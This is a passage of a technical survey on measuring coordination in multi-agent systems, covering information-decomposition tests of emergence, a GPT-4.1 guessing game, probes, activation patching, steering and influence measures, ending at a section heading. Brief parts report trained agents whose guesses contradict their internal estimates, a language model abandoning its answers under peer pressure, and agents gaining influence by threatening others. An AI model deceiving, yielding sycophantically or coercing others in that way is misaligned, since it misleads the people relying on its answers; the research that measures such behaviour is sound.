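$\Psi$ can be negative even when there is emergence, because the test subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it.

Suppose ten agents all display the same random signal, which stays constant over time. Each agent also displays its own random bit. The bits change from step to step, but the parity of their sum (whether it is odd or even) does not. Let $V$ be the signal together with this parity.

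$V$ carries 2 bits about its own future. Each agent carries 1 bit, from the signal. So $\Psi=2-10=-8$, even though no single agent carries the odd-or-even bit. The test subtracts the same 1 bit of redundant information ten times, and this overcounting gets worse as groups grow.

In January 2026, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, published a series of corrections that add the excess back. The first is

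$$\Psi^{(1,1)}=\Psi+(n-1)R$$

where $R$ is the information about $V$'s future that all $n$ parts share. In the example, this gives $-8+9=1$, which is exactly the odd-or-even bit. Further corrections deal with information shared by smaller subsets, but the number of subsets can become very large.

The team applied the first correction to the simulated birds and to recordings of six schools of ten real fish:

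| Group | Original $\Psi$ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Birds, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Birds, strong avoidance | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
| Fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The original test missed emergence in the fish and in the most orderly flock. With every correction included, that flock scored higher than the one with moderate avoidance. Rosas and colleagues had found emergence only between order and disorder, so their pattern seems to result largely from how the original test handles redundancy.

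A drawback of the corrections is that $R$ depends on how the analyst defines redundancy. The original $\Psi$ doesn't require that choice because it uses only ordinary mutual information.

A positive value of either version does not establish that agents interact. Suppose each of two drones independently picks a fire at random when an episode begins and stays there. Let $V$ be the number of drones at the left fire. $V$ carries 1.5 bits about its own future, and each drone's position carries 0.5 bits about the future of $V$, so $\Psi$ is 0.5 bits. The correction raises it to 1 bit if redundancy is defined as minimum mutual information.

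This meets the formal definition of emergence, because the count is easier to predict from both drones together than from the information each provides separately, but it isn't coordination. An analyst could test for coordination by comparing the pair with pairs of drones taken from different episodes. Those pairs would also score 0.5 bits, so the real pair's score would not be higher than theirs.

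### Ten language models and a hidden number

The most detailed use of these tests on a group of AI agents is Riedl's experiment in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. The agents were copies of GPT-4.1 that Riedl prompted but did not train together, so the results are about how prompts affect a group and are not direct evidence about teams that learn jointly.

In each round, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others there are or what the others guess. The only feedback is whether the total was too high or too low.

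The prompts include advice to start from the middle of the remaining range, which is a good strategy for one player. But ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so some agents have to guess differently from others to reach a total of 137.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** the agents receive only the instructions for the game.
- **Persona:** each agent also receives a character with a name, a job and a personality.
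- **Persona and others:** each agent has a persona and is also told to consider what the others might guess.

The group variable $V$ was the difference between the total and the target. Riedl calculated $\Psi$, as well as the synergy between each pair of agents about their own next two guesses and the information that three agents' guesses jointly provide about the group's next error. The program reduced each guess to "high" or "low" so that these measures could be calculated from short games.

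Riedl compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which destroys stable individual roles. The other disrupts the order of the rounds. Riedl writes in the main text that this one preserves each agent's own dynamics, but the version in the appendix moves short blocks of rounds for all the agents together. That would disrupt each agent's own dynamics too, so a group could score higher than its shuffled data just because its members are individually predictable, as with the drones that never changed fires.

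Only about 3.5% of groups had a statistically significant $\Psi$ on their own, less than the 5% expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups. After subtracting the shuffled baseline, the typical $\Psi$ was above zero in all three conditions. The evidence was strongest in the plain condition ($p\approx10^{-16}$) and weakest in the one where agents considered the others ($p=0.02$).

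The results for pairwise synergy depended heavily on the method:

| Test of pairwise synergy | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with a significant result, guesses in two categories | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| $p$-value with three categories and time trends removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| $p$-value with three categories, compared with simple guessers | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

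The "simple guessers" in the last row are simulated agents that always choose the middle of the remaining range. Riedl regards comparison with them as the stricter test because it removes patterns that come from agents following the same feedback independently. That is a good reason to prefer it. But changing the baseline reverses which groups appear to have synergy, and a $p$-value of 0.025 is modest support for the one condition that passes.

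The three-agent measure gave a clearer result. It was close to zero in the plain and persona conditions and well above zero when agents considered the others ($p\approx10^{-14}$). However, three agents together provided no more information than the best pair among them. Riedl concludes that groups in this last condition relied on agents aligning with a common pattern rather than on complex three-way combinations. Agents that considered the others also differed from one another most consistently.

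### Did synergy help the groups succeed?

The prompts changed the measures of coordination more than they changed the success rate, which did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

Riedl also found that, across individual groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their combination did ($\beta=0.24$, $p=0.014$). In the statistical model, more redundancy increased the benefit of synergy by 27%, and vice versa. Riedl suggests that a group needs redundancy to keep its members aligned on a shared goal, and synergy so that their contributions complement each other.

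Groups stop playing once they succeed, so unsuccessful groups have more time to develop complicated patterns. Riedl therefore measured synergy only in the first ten rounds, and used statistical weights to account for the 23% of groups that had finished by then. This correction is sensible, but the experiment randomized only the prompts and not synergy, so some other feature of the groups could have produced both the synergy and the success. An analysis of whether the third prompt improved results by increasing synergy fell just short of statistical significance ($p=0.053$).

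Four other models gave mixed results. Groups of the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded in 5.5% to 14% of games, compared with 51% to 75% for the other three. Three of the four models succeeded less often with both personas and the instruction to consider others than with personas alone. Qwen3's success rate fell from 71% to 58%, and its agents often got stuck trying to reconcile the feedback with what the others might be doing.

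### Should claims of emergence rest on information decomposition?

Researchers use "synergy" for several different things, such as a team outperforming its members or parts of a network interacting. Without a common definition, they can't compare claims of emergence or properly dispute them. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, October 2026) proposes that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

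This would make claims of emergence more precise, because a high team score would no longer be enough and the claim would have to specify the parts, the outcome and the amount of synergy. But the random drones have a full bit of synergy about success, so even a correct claim of emergence would not show that a team had learned to coordinate.

The choice of decomposition is open to serious objection. In the earlier example of drones that each stay at a randomly chosen fire, suppose the target is both drones' next positions. Each drone carries 1 bit of information about the target, and the two together carry 2. The natural description is that each drone has 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy. Minimum mutual information instead gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, even though the drones choose their fires independently.

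Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that this definition can find redundancy between unrelated sources. They also accept that no definition is best for every purpose, since some of the properties researchers want are incompatible. They advise trying at least two definitions and checking the method on simple cases with known answers, including exclusive-or.

Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, address the same problem with a geometric definition of synergy. They build the closest approximation to the data from models in which each source acts alone, and define synergy as the distance between that approximation and the data. This gives a principled reason for one definition, but it also adds another definition to those already proposed.

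The result also depends on the choice of group variable. For example, a flock's centre might pass the test while its average speed fails. Testing many variables and reporting only the best one would make emergence easy to find. Pairwise synergy doesn't require a group variable, but it cannot detect synergy that requires three or more agents.

These measures are also hard to estimate. With six or more sources, the full decomposition has too many terms to calculate. Estimates of mutual information from short recordings also tend to be too high, because some combinations of actions occur rarely or never, and this can make synergy appear where there is none. Reducing guesses to "high" and "low" limits the problem but discards detail.

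Riedl and Rosas discuss the objection that simpler measures would be enough. They reply that decomposition clarifies what the simpler measures detect, and that they don't want to replace those measures. This is persuasive for mutual information, which is 1 bit both for the agents copying a light and for a pair that take turns to lead. It is a less persuasive reason to calculate a full decomposition if the answer depends on a disputed definition.

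### Few applications to trained teams

Researchers have rarely applied information decomposition to teams trained by reinforcement learning. Existing work on such teams mostly uses simpler measures, often during training. For example, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (2022) uses a measure based on mutual information to encourage agents to respond to one another, and *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) draws on transfer entropy to guide how agents learn. High values of these measures in agents trained this way would partly reflect what their designers encouraged.

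Papadopoulos and Psannis applied transfer entropy to agents that played together. Two learners played a public goods game alongside three players with fixed strategies, and each player saw only how many had cooperated in the previous round. The test detected 593 of 600 real connections. But every connection ran through that count, which all the players saw, so the result can't separate influence from shared information.

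*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) contains the closest use of the emergence measures to multi-agent reinforcement learning, but it studied single agents. The "parts" were the 64 units in a layer of each agent's network. In all six environments, causal emergence in the first fifth of training predicted the final reward better than any one of five standard measures, but the five combined predicted it better in four of the six. A similar early signal might exist in teams, but this experiment didn't test that.

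Trained teams would ease the shortage of data that affected the guessing game, because an analyst can freeze the policies and record thousands of episodes. Choosing the group variable would need more care. The test requires a variable that adds no information once the state of every part is known. The number of apples in Cleanup, which seems an obvious candidate, also depends on the state of the river, so the analyst would have to count the river and the orchard as parts alongside the agents. A positive result could then come from the way apples grow, even if the agents ignored one another.

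## Looking inside the agents' networks

Researchers can rarely tell from recordings of a team whether an agent takes its teammates into account or follows a habit that happens to suit them. With access to the agents' networks, they can look for information about teammates in the *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it turns an observation into an action. They can also change those numbers and check whether the agent acts differently.

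### Probes and capture the flag

A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to recover a fact from a network's activations:

1. Record the activations over many episodes, together with the fact of interest at each moment, such as whether a teammate is carrying the flag.
2. Train the classifier to predict the fact from the activations. It is usually just a weighted sum, so that it can't do much computation of its own.
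3. Test it on episodes that played no part in its training.

In the best-known early example from a team game, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). In this video game, two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. Each agent received only the pixels on its own screen and its game points, and played with changing teammates on random maps.

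The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and applied them to the past, present and future, which gave 200 facts to look for. They trained the probes on 4.5 million game situations. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a moment when the fact is true higher than a moment when it is false, so guessing gives 50%. The score was 91% for whether both flags were lying away from their bases, compared with 70% for an agent trained by simple self-play.

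During training, facts about the agent's own base became decodable from its network first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Facts about the teammate became decodable later. One neuron was active if and only if the teammate held the flag. This information was spread over many neurons after 45,000 training games and concentrated in that one neuron by about 200,000.

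Jaderberg and colleagues also cut games into two-second segments, compressed each with an autoencoder and sorted the results into 32 clusters of behaviour. These included defending the home base, waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, and following a teammate. Following became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while home defence was most prominent towards the end.

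None of this shows that the agent would play differently without the teammate neuron. The screen also displays flag status, so the neuron may do little more than register the display. A useful control is to train a second probe on the raw observation, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for a single agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. If that probe does equally well, the agent's network has probably added nothing to what the observation already contains.

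### Information about a partner

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to play Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent could decide which job its partner did. Its network had a *hidden state*, which carries information from one time step to the next, but the agent received no reward for keeping track of its partner.

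Probes could not recover the partner's speeds from the hidden state at the start of an episode, but they became more accurate as the agent watched the partner work. They were much less accurate for an agent that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign their jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to model their partners when they can use the information.

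That is plausible, and the trained agent's partners did tend to spend more time on the job they were faster at. But some of the difference between the probes may come from the job assignments. An agent that keeps assigning its partner to serving probably encodes that decision in its hidden state, and a probe could use it to predict that the partner serves quickly. Accuracy also rose during episodes for an agent that had trained with only one partner. That agent had never needed to tell partners apart, so decodable information can be a by-product of what an agent has observed.

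These partners had fixed policies, but agents that learn together may have less need to keep track of one another. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), four agents learned simple conventions that let them succeed without relying on their observations or memory. The conventions failed when the researchers replaced two of the agents with ones that followed fixed policies. In a team like this, a probe for teammates' positions might find nothing, or find information that the agents don't use to coordinate.

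### Changing the activations

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. With the two firefighting drones, it could work like this:

1. Put the second drone at the left fire and save the first drone's activations.
2. Put the second drone at the right fire and leave everything else the same.
3. While the first drone's network processes this new situation, replace some of its activations with the saved ones.
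4. Check whether the first drone now acts as if its teammate were on the left.

If patching changes the drone's action, the replaced activations carry information about the teammate that affects the drone's choice. Moving the teammate, as in the humanoid football study, can show that a player responds, but patching also shows where in the network the response occurs. A negative result is harder to interpret because the same information may reach the output by two routes, and replacing only one would then leave the action unchanged.

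*Steering* pushes activations in a chosen direction. A common version uses the difference between two averages:

$$h'=h+\alpha(\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-})$$

where $h$ is the current activations, $\bar h_{+}$ and $\bar h_{-}$ are their averages in episodes with and without the desired behaviour, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) tests methods of this type on a single agent that can reach its goal by two routes, and contrasts successful episodes along each. Agents on different routes are also in different places, so such a direction may partly encode location rather than a preference for one route.

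Individual neurons often mix several quantities, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains. Sparse autoencoders, which Yan and colleagues applied to Diplomacy transcripts, can help to separate them. For a trained policy, the input $x$ is the policy's own activations, and training the autoencoder minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

where $\hat x$ is the version of $x$ rebuilt from the features $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for active features. An analyst can then change a feature and convert the features back into activations for the policy.

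Researchers have also applied these methods to groups of language models. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) uses probes and patching on a model whose peers press it to change its answer. Under strong pressure from named peers, the model changed its answer on about 76% of questions. A probe for the right answer, trained without pressure, was correct only 19% of the time at the last layer under this pressure, below the 25% expected from guessing. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) looks for directions that correspond to roles, to stop agents from doing one another's jobs.

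### Policies that act through named concepts

Patching requires an analyst to find where a network keeps information about teammates. Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, avoided this search by fixing the location in advance. Their *concept bottleneck policy* works in two stages:

$$o_i\rightarrow\hat c_i\rightarrow a_i$$

The network turns agent $i$'s observation $o_i$ into estimates $\hat c_i$ of named concepts, such as its teammate's position or whether the teammate is carrying soup. It then chooses the action $a_i$ from those estimates alone. Training minimises

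$$L=L_{RL}+\lambda L_C$$

where $L_{RL}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and $L_C$ penalises inaccurate estimates. This requires an environment that can supply the true values.

The design has to be in place before training, even though the analysis happens afterward. Grupen and colleagues report that their policies perform as well as ordinary ones, but a team retrained with this design could earn the same reward as the original and still coordinate differently.

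An analyst can test for coordination by overwriting an agent's estimates about its teammate with a fixed value and measuring how far reward falls. Grupen's dissertation applies this test to pairs of cooks in a kitchen with a full set of ingredients and tools on each side. In one pair, one cook took tomatoes to the pot while the other fetched and delivered the soup, and overwriting the teammate estimates made reward collapse. In another pair, each cook worked alone on its own side, and overwriting the estimates had no effect on reward.

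Overwriting one concept at a time showed that the coordinating cooks relied almost entirely on the direction their teammate was facing. Performance also dropped when the replacement values came from recorded play, so the drop wasn't caused by unfamiliar input. When Grupen trained new policies without this concept, the agents relied instead on whether the teammate had soup. Each pair therefore relied on a convention it had learned, rather than on something the kitchen required.

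A drop in reward means that the agent uses information about its teammate, but perhaps only to avoid collisions. If reward doesn't drop, the agents may still be coordinating. Two cooks, for example, might coordinate through the contents of the pot, without either needing to estimate the other's position.

The test for idle agents overwrites an agent's estimates about itself. If the agent is productive, this should disrupt it and lower the team's reward. Reward fell sharply when both cooks contributed, fell slightly when only one was productive but they shared a workspace, and stayed the same when one cook never moved. The test could wrongly label an agent idle if it helps by standing still, for example by blocking a doorway, or if a teammate takes over its work.

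Grupen used the same method to identify roles in capture the flag. One red agent did worse when he overwrote its estimates about itself, the main blue attacker or its own flag, which suggests it was a defender. The other red agent relied on its estimates about both flags and all the other players, as an attacker would. Recordings confirmed these roles.

In Cleanup, Grupen overwrote each concept in turn and recorded all the agents' rewards each time. He then used a regression to link changes that had similar effects on those rewards. The regression showed no link between agents 1 and 2, although they had appeared to coordinate because their rewards were correlated when he changed their concepts. It did link two of agent 1's own concepts, the nearest pollution and the direction agent 4 was facing. Agent 4 cleaned the river, and agent 1 used both cues to decide when to collect the new apples.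 Disrupting either cue made agent 1 collide with agent 2, which explains the correlation between their rewards.

This would have been hard to find by comparing rewards alone. But a link in the regression means only that two changes had similar consequences. The explanation involving agent 4's cleaning also depends on the agents' recorded behavior.

### Explaining ordinary trained networks

Poupart and colleagues favour explaining trained networks directly. They argue that designs built to be interpretable from the start scale poorly to complex tasks and many agents, often reduce performance, and fail to capture emergent behaviour.

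The paper contains no experiments. Researchers had already used Shapley values and measures of behavioural diversity to analyse trained teams, and had steered single agents towards different goals. The paper's proposals for team identification and swarm coordination go beyond that earlier work.

To identify teams, Poupart and colleagues suggest analysing a *mixing network*. In QMIX, each agent has a network that estimates the value of its own actions, and a mixing network combines these values into one value for the team:

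$$Q_{tot}=w_2(s)^\top f\big(W_1(s)^\top\mathbf q+b_1(s)\big)+b_2(s)$$

Here $\mathbf q$ is the list of the agents' values and $f$ is a nonlinear function. Other networks compute the weights $W_1$ and $w_2$ and the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ from the state $s$. The weights are never negative, so raising one agent's value can't lower the team's. $W_1$ has one row per agent; in an example from *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2021), it has three rows and 32 columns.

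*Non-negative matrix factorisation* approximates such a matrix as the product of two smaller ones. For four agents, it might give

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&4&0&0\\2&2&0&0\\0&0&3&3\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\\0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix on the right puts agents 1 and 2 in one group and agents 3 and 4 in another.

This proposal appears to be untested on trained teams, and it may not work. The weights change with the state, so the groups could change at every step. Designers also discard the mixing network after training, as *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) describes, so agents don't use it when they act. Its weights reflect how training combined the agents' values, which may not match how the agents depend on one another.

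There may also be little structure to find. The QMIX paper *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that the mixing learned in a StarCraft battle with two types of unit was approximately linear, and similar for all agents and time steps. If mixing is linear, the network adds up the agents' values, and nothing in it represents a particular pair working together.

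*Learning to Transfer Role Assignment Across Team Sizes* (2022) interprets mixing weights as the probabilities of choosing each agent for a role. But the mixing network is designed for that purpose, so the results don't show that roles can be recovered from an ordinary mixing network.

Poupart and colleagues suggest measuring each agent's contribution with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which requires less computation than Shapley values. It works backwards from a network's output, dividing that output among the inputs that produced it. Somebody would have to design rules for dividing a team's result among agents, and the idea also seems to be untested.

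Their proposal for swarms is to steer activations so that agents become more cooperative or share out goals better, for example by alternating between places where they collect resources. The closest later test is by Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*. They started with a trained policy that flies eight quadrotors to their goals and left its weights unchanged. The method has four steps:

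1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the policy's activations.
2. Choose the features that correlate most consistently with the behaviour of interest, such as how well the quadrotors form a square.
3. Train a second, smaller policy that adjusts each chosen feature $z_j$ at every step, using a multiplier $m_j$ and an offset $c_j$:

$$z'_j=m_jz_j+c_j$$

4. Convert the adjusted features back into activations and let the original policy choose the action.

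In one task, two groups of four quadrotors had to keep a square formation with half-metre sides while flying around obstacles. Das and colleagues report success in simulation and in real flights. Without the edits, the quadrotors spread out around obstacles.

This is good evidence that editing activations can coordinate a group, but weaker evidence about coordination in the original policy. The second policy receives information about teammates' positions and earns reward for keeping the square, so it may supply the coordination itself. In another task, the edited quadrotors learned to avoid surveillance cameras, which were absent from the original policy's training. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a network already contained the behaviour. A fixed edit, chosen in advance, would be a better test because it can't add new information during the flight.

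Poupart and colleagues warn that explanations of trained networks can be illusory and often have limited predictive power. They call for standard evaluations, including tests in situations outside the training data.

### Attention as evidence of importance

An *attention layer* gives each source of information an explicit weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average. An agent's attention weights don't necessarily show which other agents most affect its decisions.

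Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, compared such weights with data from people. They trained up to 1,000 agents to guess whether a hidden value was 0 or 1. Some agents received a noisy hint, and every agent could see its neighbours' previous guesses. At each step, an agent could guess or wait. Its reward was

$$r=\alpha T+(1-\alpha)C$$

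where $T$ rewards accuracy and $C$ rewards agreement with neighbours. An attention layer combined the neighbours' guesses.

The agents' connections came from 1,000 users in the machine-learning community on Bluesky, a social network. The researchers compared the learned attention with how users distributed their likes. Their measure of how important agent $i$ appears to others is

$$C_{PI}(i)=\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}d_j\,w_{ji}$$

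where $N_i$ is the set of agents that observe $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the attention that $j$ gives to $i$, and $d_j$ is the number of agents that $j$ observes (both $N_i$ and $d_j$ include the agent itself). If everybody divides attention equally, every score is 1. The distribution of scores was closest to the Bluesky data at $\alpha=0.2$, when agreement made up 80% of the reward weighting.

That result is notable because the agents never trained on the likes, but it is modest evidence about how people behave. The comparison is between distributions, so it doesn't show that the model identified the right users as important. The learned weights were only competitive with the best simple formulas, one of which is based on how many contacts two users share. They also missed a group of users with few observers but high importance scores. The match was poor on a network of US Congress members. Seier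 and colleagues attribute this to motives, such as political influence, that their model leaves out.

The model also has no single attention weight for each connection, because an agent's attention depends on its neighbours' guesses as well as on who they are. Seier and colleagues averaged the weights over 4,000 time steps. Calculating them with all guesses set equal instead usually changed them by only about 1%.

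More generally, later layers can discard or reverse what the attention layer passes on, so a neighbour with a large weight may not affect the agent's guess at all. To measure a neighbour's effect, an analyst would have to change only that neighbour's guess. Seier and colleagues did test whether identity matters to the group by training without identity labels. Accuracy fell considerably on the two social-media networks, where neighbours stay the same, so agents there seem to benefit from knowing who made each guess.

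The researchers also added a probe to the same model, an extra output trained to estimate the hidden value from each agent's internal state while the rest of the network was frozen. They called an agent dishonest if its guess contradicted this estimate, and found more dishonest agents when rewards favoured agreement. Those agents tended to have hints that opposed the majority, which supports the interpretation that they were dishonest. But the probe measures only what can be decoded from an agent's state, and the agent may not use that information when it guesses.

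### When agents share a network

All 1,000 agents in this model share one network. The version whose size the paper reports has 35,102 parameters. Only 8,000 of these are specific to individual agents, with eight representing each agent's learned identity. Changing any of the other parameters can affect every agent, so no neuron belongs to a single agent.

In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one policy controls every agent. Its inputs include the agent's label, its view of the state, its own task and the other agents' tasks. From these, the policy computes an internal summary that may encode whether to help another agent. If an analyst found a "helping" feature in that summary, every agent's network would contain it, and the inputs would determine which agent takes the helper role.

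An analyst can intervene on one agent even when the agents share weights, because each agent has its own activations. Das and colleagues' quadrotors share a policy, but the method edits each one's activations separately. Deleting a neuron from the shared weights affects every agent. If a team of cleaners and eaters then collected fewer apples, the analyst wouldn't know whether the cleaning, the eating or both had suffered.

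The role may also depend on something outside the weights. Suppose two drones share a network, and drone 1 always takes the left fire. Several changes could help to find out why:

| Change | What the role depends on if the drones swap fires |
|---|---|
| Swap their identity labels | The labels |
| Swap their starting positions | What each drone observes |
| Swap their hidden states partway through | What each drone observed earlier |

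The two robots that carried a bar with a shared policy would be sensitive to a change in what each one observes.

Some of the coordination may depend on information stored in the agents' surroundings rather than in their networks. *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2026) trains one shared policy for agents placed in a simulated ant swarm, which has its own rules of behaviour. "Stigmergic" agents coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings, as ants do with scent trails. Inspecting the policy could explain how an agent responds to a trail, but the record of where others have been is in the trail. If an analyst erased the trail without changing any of the networks, the swarm might lose its coordination.

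## Measuring influence between agents and finding leaders

To find out whether one agent affects another, a researcher can change what the first does, keep everything else the same, and check whether the second behaves differently. The researcher only needs to be able to query the second agent's policy.

### The influence measure

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) turned this test into a numerical measure in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The measure applies to two agents, $k$ and $j$, where $j$ can observe $k$'s action before choosing its own.

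1. Record $k$'s action and $j$'s action probabilities at one moment.
2. Substitute each action that $k$ could have taken, and recalculate $j$'s probabilities each time.
3. Average the results, weighting each by how likely $k$ was to take that action. This is how $j$ would behave if it didn't know what $k$ had done.
4. Measure how far $j$'s actual probabilities are from this average.

In symbols, the influence of $k$ on $j$ is

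$$c^{k\to j}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde a^k}p(a^j\mid\tilde a^k,s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k\mid s^j)\Big)$$

where $s^j$ is everything else that $j$ observes or remembers, and $\tilde a^k$ runs over $k$'s possible actions. Adding up the scores for all the other agents gives $k$'s influence on the group.

Suppose $k$ goes left or right with equal probability, and $j$ copies it with probability 0.9. If $k$ goes left, $j$ goes left with probability 0.9, compared with an average of 0.5. The influence is

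$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53\text{ bits}.$$

Perfect copying would give 1 bit, and ignoring $k$ would give 0.

Averaged over $k$'s actions, this equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions in that situation. The test holds the situation fixed, so a common signal can't produce a positive score. If the two agents that follow a coloured light both see red, changing one agent's action has no effect on the other's. Their influence on each other is 0 bits, although their recorded actions share 1 bit of mutual information.

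The score also depends on how often $k$ takes each action. If $k$ goes left 90% of the time and $j$ copies it as before, a move to the left scores only 0.04 bits, while a move to the right scores 1.79 bits. If $k$ always goes left, the score is 0, even if $j$ would react strongly to a change. To measure how $j$ would react, an analyst can give $k$'s possible actions equal weight in step 3, which brings the score back to 0.53 bits.

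If $j$ only learns what $k$ did by seeing $k$ move, the analyst has to carry out the changed action in a simulator and query $j$ one step later. An analyst without access to $j$'s policy can instead use a model that predicts $j$'s actions, which Jaques and colleagues also tested. Any errors in the model then carry over to the score.

### Signalling through movement

Jaques and colleagues first used the measure as a training reward, added to the game's own reward, so their results are weaker evidence about teams trained only on the task.

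In one group playing Cleanup, a single agent received the influence reward, and its movements became a simple code for whether there were apples. It moved only when going after an apple and otherwise stood still, while the others kept wandering. At one moment of high influence, it moved towards an apple that a second agent couldn't see, and the second agent's action probabilities changed. At another, it did not go towards the orchard, which indicated to an agent cleaning the river that no apples had grown yet.

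The measure was useful here because it picked out the moments worth looking at. But the researchers found this behaviour by examining high-scoring groups, so the finding doesn't show how common such signals are. The agents' networks also received other agents' actions as input, even when those agents were out of view. Agents that received only the actions of teammates in view might not develop the same code.

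In a second experiment, agents could send each other symbols. An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, so an average over a whole episode would hide how concentrated influence was in a few time steps.

### Implicit communication among pursuers

*Implicit communication* is information that others can pick up from an agent's behaviour without the agent deliberately sending it. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2021) studies it in teams of three pursuers chasing one evader. The pursuers can see each other's positions but can't send messages. The evader is programmed to run for the widest gap between pursuers. The playing area wraps around at the edges, so the evader can't simply run away for ever.

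Slow pursuers almost never catch anything at first, and so have no reward to learn from. The researchers therefore started with pursuers 1.2 times as fast as the evader and gradually slowed them down. During the earliest phase, the pursuers also gathered experience by running straight at the evader. The researchers compared the resulting team with three others:

| Team | Behaviour | Result as the pursuers get slower |
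|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Each runs straight at the evader and ignores its teammates | Success drops once they are no faster than the evader |
| Fixed roles | Same training, but without seeing teammates | Fails at 80% of the evader's speed |
| Pincer | Programmed to encircle the evader, using teammates' positions | Fails at 80% |
| Trained team | Same training, and can see teammates | Succeeds at 50% |

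The comparison with the fixed-roles team is the best evidence that the trained pursuers use each other's positions. In Grupen's dissertation, the fixed-roles pursuers couldn't see each other but still coordinated, with each one always catching the evader from the same side. The trained pursuers also had preferred sides, but adjusted them during the chase. The two teams learned separately, though, and may differ in other ways. Moving one of the trained pursuers and checking whether the others change course would be a more direct test.

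Grupen and colleagues instead measured *instantaneous coordination*, the mutual information between one agent's action and another's next action. It reached 0.375 bits per step in the trained team and no more than 0.15 in the others. In the trained team, it rose as the pursuers got slower and the task got harder. The share of steps with above-average influence reached nearly 30% in the trained team, compared with 10% to 15% in the others.

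Unlike the influence measure, this one is calculated from recordings without any intervention, so it can overstate or understate coordination. The greedy pursuers' score rose slightly at low speeds, although they ignore each other by design. Grupen and colleagues call this "phantom coordination". In one recording, three greedy pursuers happened to form a triangle around the evader for 60 steps. All three kept turning towards the evader as it zigzagged inside the triangle, which made their movements look connected. The measure understated coordination in the pincer team, which scored no more than 0.15 bits even though its pursuers use their teammates' positions at every step.

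### Influence can be harmful

In the versions of Cleanup and Harvest that Jaques and colleagues used, an agent can fire a beam that deducts 50 points from its target's score, while an apple is worth 1 point. An agent that runs away from the beam has changed its behaviour, so threatening it would count as influence. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes more generally that this measure rewards an effect on others whether or not anybody benefits.

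Jaques and colleagues accept that agents could influence each other in uncooperative ways, but in a test they built, the influence was helpful. One agent is shut in a box, and another can either let it out or eat apples, which never run out. Agents trained in the ordinary way never opened the box, while agents trained with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. Influence jumped when the trapped agent was released. However, shutting an agent in a box would also change what it does, and might produce an equally high influence score.

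They argue that messages are safer because a listener can ignore any message that doesn't help it. In their experiments, agents that were more influenced by messages earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But the data came from 100 combinations of training settings and random starting points, and settings that happened to train well could have raised both influence and reward.

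One way to separate helpful influence from other influence is to check whether the team does better afterwards. *MAGIC* (2026), another training method, counts an agent's effect on its teammates only when the team's result is better than expected. This requires reward information, which an analyst studying an already trained team may not have.

### Scoring influence from policies alone

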